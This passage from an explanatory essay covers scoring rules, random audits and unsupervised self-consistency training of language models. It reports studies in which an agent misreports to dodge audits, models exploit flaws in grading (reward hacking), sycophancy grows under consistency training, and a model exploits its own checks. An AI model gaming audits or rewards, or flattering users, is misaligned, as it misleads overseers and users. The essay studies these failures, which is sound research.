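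If students can have a bad day, a low retest score no longer proves a lie. The teacher might apply a proper score to the students he retests and give everyone else the grade they claim, but Meir and colleagues show that this works only if he retests everyone, because students who escape the retest profit from exaggerating. They solve the problem by adjusting both sets of grades. A student who claims r faces a retest with probability r. Her grade is r + 1/4 if she escapes it and 2s − 3/4 if she scores s on it. If her true average is t, her expected grade is

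(1 − r)(r + 1/4) + r(2t − 3/4) = 1/4 + t² − (r − t)²

so a false claim costs her the squared error, as under the Brier score. The same scheme would work for a forecaster who wants to state a high probability, with the outcome in place of the retest. It needs a lot of checking, however. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the teacher has to retest half the class.

### Checks that depend on the report

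In the exam scheme, high claims attract more retests, and the grades offset this. Without such an offset, a forecaster can choose her reports to avoid being checked. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models' statements about how much each part of a question influenced their answers. The researchers can test a statement by changing the relevant part several times and counting how often the answer changes, but testing every part is impractical.

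Checking only the parts that the model reports as important can discourage honest reports. A handful of tests gives a noisy result, so even an honest model loses points on average when researchers check it, and it can avoid the check by reporting the part as unimportant. In a simulation, an agent that maximized its expected score reported zero influence for 37 per cent of the parts. With a bonus for each check, the agent instead exaggerated the influence of parts that made no difference. When the researchers assigned 10 per cent of the checks without regard to the report, about 98 per cent of the agent's reports were truthful.

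When five language models saw a table of expected payoffs, they mostly chose the report with the highest payoff. They were much less strategic when they had only a description of the checking rule, so a badly designed rule might do little harm until a model works out how to exploit it.

### Adding coherence to a few known outcomes

Coherence becomes more useful once the scorer knows some outcomes. Suppose he asks about an event and its negation, applies the Brier score to the event alone, and subtracts a coherence loss computed from both reports. If the forecaster's beliefs are coherent, honest reports give her the best expected total score. Any other pair does worse, because only her true belief about the event gives the best expected Brier score, and only reports that add up to 1 minimize the coherence loss. The scorer therefore elicits an honest report on the negation without applying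 the Brier score to it.

Coherence determines an unchecked report only if that report follows from the checked ones. Suppose the scorer can look up the weather for Monday or Tuesday, but not both, and the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 on each day. Her report for rain on both days can then be anything from 0 to 0.5. It is 0.5 if she expects a two-day storm to either arrive or miss, 0.25 if she thinks the two days are independent, and 0 if she expects exactly one wet day but doesn't know which. All three beliefs imply the same probabilities for everything the scorer might see, so by Azrieli and colleagues' theorem no payment can distinguish them. The range narrows when the forecaster is more confident. If she reports 0.9 for each day, her report for both must be between 0.8 and 0.9.

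If the scorer looks up both days, he also learns whether it rained on both and can score that report. The penalty for a false report therefore depends on how he groups his checks. If he checks each day independently with probability 0.02, he sees both days once in 2,500 cases, and someone who believes the probability of rain on both days is 0.25 but reports 0.5 lowers her expected score by 0.000025. If he instead checks both days together with probability 0.02, he looks up as many records on average, but the same false report lowers her expected score by 0.00125, which is 50 times as much.

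Checking questions one at a time leaves most of a large forecast undetermined. With 20 yes-or-no questions whose answers can occur in any combination, these checks determine only 20 probabilities, not how likely each combination is. A forecaster could report those 20 honestly, multiply them as though the events were independent, and get the highest possible score without revealing anything she knows about how the events are connected.

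### Questions that the checks never reach

Random checks work only if the forecaster can't predict them. If she knows which 20 of the 1,000 questions the scorer will check, her score on the other 980 depends only on her reports. The relevant chance of a check, e, is the one she perceives, so if she can recognize questions that are too expensive to settle, e is zero for those questions even if the scorer describes his checks as random.

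The scorer cannot raise e above zero for the sea level in 2150 or the effects of a policy that nobody adopted, however much he spends. Paying for forecasts of something related, as the regulator does, would not solve the problem for 2150. The regulator can get from the trial to θ only because she and the company agree that the patient is a random draw from the population, and no similar agreement connects sea levels over the next five years with the level in 2150. Two scientists might expect identical readings until 2031 but disagree about whether an ice sheet will collapse a century later, and no payment based on the early readings could reveal which of them holds which view.

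Scoring a forecaster on the questions that can be checked gives her no reason to be honest on the rest. She scores just as well if she is honest on the checkable questions and says whatever suits her on the others. If she has a general habit of honesty, it may still be reasonable to expect honest answers on both. However, a good record on short-range forecasts doesn't show that she is good at long-range ones.

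A scorer who can settle a few of the hard questions, even at great expense, should therefore include them in the draw. If such a question has a one in a thousand chance of being drawn, the average penalty for reporting 0.5 instead of 0.9 is only 0.00016. The scorer can increase that penalty by raising the stakes, but only if the chance is above zero.

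## Training language models to agree with themselves

Developers of language models face the same shortage of checkable answers. They often train a model by rewarding answers that match a known correct one, but correct answers are costly to collect and get harder to find as models approach expert ability. Some methods therefore reward a model for agreeing with itself. In the most common one, the model answers each question several times, and every answer that matches the majority earns a reward of 1.

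This reward depends only on the model's outputs, so the earlier proof applies to it, even though those outputs are mostly answers rather than stated probabilities. The same outputs would earn the most reward whatever information the model has.

Some of these methods still make models more accurate, at least for a while. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the outputs that maximize a reward, not the ones that a training run will reach. Training starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict a huge amount of text, and changes it in small steps. It may stop long before it reaches a maximum, and if there are several maxima, which one it approaches can depend on the starting point.

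### Two maxima and one starting point

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question three times, and the probability of a yes is p each time. If all three answers agree, each earns 1. Otherwise two of the three do. The average reward per answer is

1 − p(1 − p)

which is 0.75 when p is one half and 1 when p is 0 or 1. Always answering yes and always answering no both earn the maximum, whichever is right.

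Training adjusts the log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)) rather than p itself. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows that the average update to z is proportional to

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive if p is above one half and negative if it is below. A model that starts at 0.6 therefore moves towards always answering yes, and one that starts at 0.4 moves towards always answering no.

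Now suppose there are many such questions. On each one the model gives its preferred answer 60 per cent of the time, and that answer is right for 80 per cent of the questions. Before training, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If training sharpens the model's answers to each question separately, until it always gives its preferred one, its accuracy rises to 0.8. The improvement comes from what the model already knew. But the same training would make a model less accurate if most of its preferred answers were wrong.

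### A medical model that answered yes to everything

Training can also erase what a model has learned. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images. When they reworded yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, the model changed its answer to 14.6 per cent of them.

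They first trained the model only to give yes and no the same probabilities under both wordings of a question. Within one pass through the training data, it answered yes to every question regardless of the image, and its accuracy fell to chance because half of the 158 right answers in the test set were yes. The model could have satisfied the penalty equally well by keeping its original answers and making them consistent, but ignoring the question is an easy way to become insensitive to its wording.

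The researchers then added a penalty for wrong answers, using 500 pairs of questions with known answers. Changed answers fell to 4.4 per cent. Accuracy was 82.3 per cent, against 84.2 before training, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 250 questions from a Spanish collection of X-rays not used in training, changed answers fell from 13.6 to 7.8 per cent and accuracy rose from 66.4 to 69.4. The known answers may also have contributed to the greater consistency, because a model that gives two different answers to the same question must get one of them wrong.

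### Rewards that help at first and fail later

Models trained on maths problems often improve before they collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards that can be calculated without the correct answers. Four of them use the probabilities that a language model gives to every possible next token (a short piece of text).

| Reward | Calculation | How training failed |
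|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0 | slow decline |
| Self-certainty | average divergence between a uniform distribution and the next-token probabilities | slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | minus the average entropy of the next-token probabilities | repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | average log-probability of the tokens written | repetitive text |
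| Probability | product of the probabilities of the tokens written | very short answers |

The product of the token probabilities favours short answers because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. Averaging over tokens avoids this fault, but a model can raise the average by repeating itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.

He et al. trained the small pretrained model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Changing the training settings affected when this happened but rarely prevented it. Even the most stable settings led to a collapse after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems.

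The researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases the model kept its original answer, right or wrong, and became more confident in it. In two cases it went from a wrong answer to the right one, and in one case from right to wrong.

However, training on one problem can change the answers to others. The researchers also trained the model on each of six problems where the answer with the highest reward was usually wrong. Its answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. The reward contained no information about those two problems, so the improvement must have come through parameters the problems share.

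Majority-vote training stayed stable for 600 updates with 32 or 128 training problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Every update used 32 problems, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set but fewer than 40 times in the set of 512. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set makes the model more confident about those particular problems without changing its general behaviour much. Consistent with this, the model trained on 32 problems drifted only about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512.

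### Why more problems can cause a collapse

Ding offers a more detailed explanation. Some of a model's parameters affect all its answers alike, for example by making yes more likely everywhere. In his simplified model, the log-odds of yes on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ affects only problem i, v affects every problem, and λ measures how strongly. With N problems, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training, while v gets a push from all of them. The average update to zᵢ is then proportional to

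F(zᵢ)/N + λ² × (the average of F over all problems)

Suppose the model leans towards yes on half the problems, with log-odds of a, and towards no on the other half, with log-odds of −a. The two halves' effects on v cancel, and each problem sharpens separately. But the model's answers are random samples, so v will drift slightly. If the drift raises all the log-odds by a small amount w, the average of F changes from zero to about F′(a)w, where F′ is the slope of F. The slope is positive, and the shift grows, as long as the model gives its preferred answer less than about 79 per cent of the time. Above that level, the slope is negative and the shift shrinks.

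The result depends on whether the problems become confident before the shift takes over. Sharpening takes N times as long with N problems, but the rate at which the shift grows doesn't depend on N. More problems therefore give it more time. Before the problems pass the 79 per cent level, it grows by a factor of e^Λ, where

Λ = λ²N ln(F*/F(a))

and F* is the highest value of F, about 0.096. A shift that starts with size δ takes over once δe^Λ is about 1, so the critical number of problems is roughly

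ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F(a)))

In Ding's simulations, the takeover happened when Λ was about 2.6. If λ is 0.1 and the model starts by giving its preferred answer 62 per cent of the time, the predicted threshold is about 510 problems. The simulated threshold was 536. Above that threshold, the reward rose to 1 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent, because the model gave every problem the same answer. Doubling λ cuts the predicted threshold to about a quarter.

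Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to judge whether three digits add up to more than three others. He first trained it on correct answers, then on majority votes. Collapse became more common as he added problems or made the initial answers less certain. The network never collapsed after he redesigned it so that no parameter could shift all its answers in the same direction. Collapse returned when he added a shared shift back, and almost every run collapsed once that shift was strong enough.

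This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the formula is poor at predicting whether a real network will collapse. Predictions based on the network before majority-vote training were right in 71 per cent of cases, no more often than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been stable according to the formula collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding didn't test any pretrained language models.

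He also tried a bonus for keeping the overall numbers of yes and no answers balanced. In the simplified model, this prevented the collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, it stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned a balanced pattern of confident answers unrelated to the sums. The bonus had ruled out one uninformative solution but left others with an equally good reward.

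### When wrong votes cancel out

Shared parameters can also spread correct answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that when a model trains on a typical batch of problems, each problem's own reward accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem. The rest comes from the other problems in the batch. A wrong majority vote therefore does little harm by itself, and many wrong votes do serious harm only if they push the model in the same direction.

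The researchers compared the updates that majority votes and correct answers would produce from the same responses. On all five models they tested, the two average updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In one batch the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the majority-vote update would still have made right answers more likely on 82 per cent of them.

They also tested rewards with deliberate errors on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In the table, a cosine of 1 means the update points in the same direction as the one from correct answers, 0 means the two are unrelated, and a negative number means the update points partly the opposite way.

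| Reward | Responses rewarded wrongly | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct answers, with random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct answers, with errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Correct answers, with errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The estimate can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error. If a scorer reverses each reward at random with probability ε, the average update is 1 − 2ε times the correct one. This factor, which also appeared earlier for a source that is wrong at a known rate, makes the update smaller without changing its direction. The errors that depend on length are much more harmful because, on every problem, they reward long wrong answers and penalize short right ones, or the reverse.

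Majority votes work here because the pretrained model already answers many questions correctly. Where the majority is right, scoring answers against the vote gives the same rewards as scoring them against the correct answer, and the remaining errors have little in common. Wilson and colleagues expect the method to do worse on widely shared misconceptions, where many votes are wrong for the same reason.

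Training on correct answers also improved accuracy more than majority-vote training did. Before training, the majority answer of Qwen3-4B-Base was right on 74.7 per cent of a standard set of maths problems. After 20 updates, it was right on 77.2 per cent with majority-vote training and 84.5 per cent with correct answers. These runs were too short to rule out Ding's kind of collapse, in which a small shared error grows over time. Over the nine updates examined for this, the errors added up slightly faster than random ones would.

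### Internal Coherence Maximization

In majority-vote training, the model that supplies the votes changes along with the rewards. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead keep a pretrained model fixed while they search for a good set of labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a collection of claims true or false. It looks for labels with a high value of

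α × Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, P is the probability the pretrained model assigns to that label given the other examples, and α sets the weight of the first term. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns a higher probability, and repairs any contradictions. It always keeps a change that improves the total and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, so that it can escape poor solutions.

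The researchers then trained the model on the labels the search had found. The table compares its accuracy with that of models trained on external labels and that of Contrast-Consistent Search, the probing method described earlier.

| Task | ICM | Outside labels | Contrast-Consistent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
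| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

The outside labels were correct answers except in the third row, where they were individual people's judgements. On the blog posts, people were right only about 60 per cent of the time.

Giving every claim the same label scores well on the first term alone, but it is uninformative. If all the other claims are labeled "false", the model will confidently predict that the next one is false too. The rules against contradictions are meant to prevent this. When two responses are compared, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must get opposite labels. Without this rule, the search almost always gave every comparison the same label.

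For the maths solutions and misconceptions, the only rule was that two different answers to a question can't both be true. This allowed every answer to be labelled false, and those labels would also be easy to predict. The search still found accurate labels, and on the misconceptions it rarely gave every claim the same label even without the rule. So the search's success on these tasks must depend partly on the path it takes.

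The pretrained model also helps to choose between coherent sets of labels. One of the researchers' examples compares honesty with lying, and writing correct code with cheating on software tests. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless is coherent, but so is labeling lying and cheating as more harmless. The pretrained model assigns the first set a higher probability because it has learned how people use the word "harmless". Even when the researchers started the search with entirely wrong labels, accuracy fell only moderately.

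ICM fails if the pretrained model doesn't associate the task with the concept the researchers have in mind. When Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better, ICM did no better than chance.

In a larger test, they used the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses and trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with the resulting reward model. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from a different reward model, the one used to produce Claude 4 Opus, so they measure agreement with that reward model's standards.

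### Compression under a pretrained prior

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* explains such results in terms of compression. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under a chosen prior:

log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + log P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

If the logarithms are base 2, the negative of this number is the length in bits of the shortest code for the answers, apart from rounding. So the most coherent answers are those that compress most under the prior. This sense of "coherent" differs from obeying the laws of probability, and it depends heavily on the prior.

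If a prior treats each of 20 yes-or-no questions as a fair coin toss, every set of answers takes 20 bits to encode, so coherence gives no reason to prefer one set to another. Suppose the prior instead comes from a pretrained model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on each question. If the questions are unrelated, the full set of right answers takes about 3 bits, and replacing a right answer with a wrong one adds about 3.2. If the model gave 0.9 to a popular misconception, the misconception would take fewer bits than the right answer. In practice the questions are related, so a sensible answer to one can make sensible answers to others more likely.

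A score based on a fixed prior still doesn't elicit a new forecaster's belief. It resembles the earlier penalty for distance from 0.3, with the pretrained model's probabilities in place of 0.3. Those probabilities contain information about the world because the model learned from text written by people who had observed it.

The paper proves a result for training with some correct labels, using methods that maximize accuracy on those labels minus a penalty for answers that take many bits to describe. Among the available priors, the one closest to the process that generates the correct answers gives the best worst-case accuracy guarantee. A pretrained model is the best practical candidate because it has learned from so much data. The guarantee is a lower bound, so another prior may be more accurate in some cases. For training without labels, the paper offers a conjecture about when the same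 approach works.

Keeping the source of the labels fixed isn't always better. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original pretrained model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current one, but that training on them gave much less of the benefit that comes from training on correct answers. Votes from the current model change as it improves, although the same feedback can amplify a shared error.

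### Making bad behaviour more consistent

A model can behave badly in a consistent way. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave models undesirable habits and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The 108 test models had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Some methods trained a model on its own most confident answers or its own revisions, and others trained it to respond similarly to different versions of a prompt.

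Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its grading. The two most effective methods reduced it in 80 per cent of runs. Consistency training also usually reduced a broad tendency towards harmful behaviour that models had acquired from narrow training, for example on risky financial advice. But it usually increased sycophancy, measured by whether a model agreed with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. Sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the method.

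Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several responses makes bad behaviour more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to be bad, and less common if they are less likely to be bad. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's responses are sycophantic, and a method picks the most confident of three. If sycophantic responses are always more confident than the others, the method picks a sycophantic response 78 per cent of the time. If they are always less confident, it does so 6 per cent of the time.

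However, much of the reduction in the less stable habits also appeared when the researchers trained models on their own responses without selecting among them, so selection wasn't the main cause of the improvements. Selection and revision did contribute to the increase in sycophancy. All the models had learned their bad habits from special training, so habits that arise in ordinary development might respond differently.

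### What separates gains from collapse

A good starting model helps a lot. He and colleagues trained seven models on majority votes and counted how many updates it took until almost none of the rewards matched the correct answers. The count ranged from 14 to 195, and the models that took longer to reach that point also tended to gain more from training on correct answers.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 1,024 problems in each of several subjects. Training on majority votes led to lasting improvement only in a model with extensive extra training on mathematics, and only in maths and science. A general model improved for a while on science, then collapsed after 500 updates as its answers became the same. The self-certainty reward led to collapse in every case.

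A Llama model with 3 billion parameters failed to learn from majority votes until the researchers trained it on worked solutions whose final answers they had verified. It improved most when they also trained it beforehand on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning steps didn't work. The later rewards used no correct answers, but the verified solutions had already supplied some.

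Limiting the training can preserve early gains. When He and colleagues trained a model on just 40 competition problems, its accuracy rose and stayed up, both on those problems and on another set. Even when they chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong, accuracy on other problems improved. He and colleagues cite other researchers' evidence that early gains come partly from learning to present answers in the right format, so the model may not have learned new mathematics.

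Longer training needs a reward that stays accurate as the model changes. A program that checks proofs or runs code can provide one, because a model can't write a correct solution to a problem it can't solve. Known answers and later outcomes can too.

He and colleagues tried a version in which a model checked its own work. The task was to combine given numbers to reach a target, which is much harder than checking a proposed solution. Around update 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model exploited weaknesses in its checking, but they recovered and the model kept improving. The result depended on how well the model could check. One pretrained model succeeded with only one of two sets of checking instructions, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.
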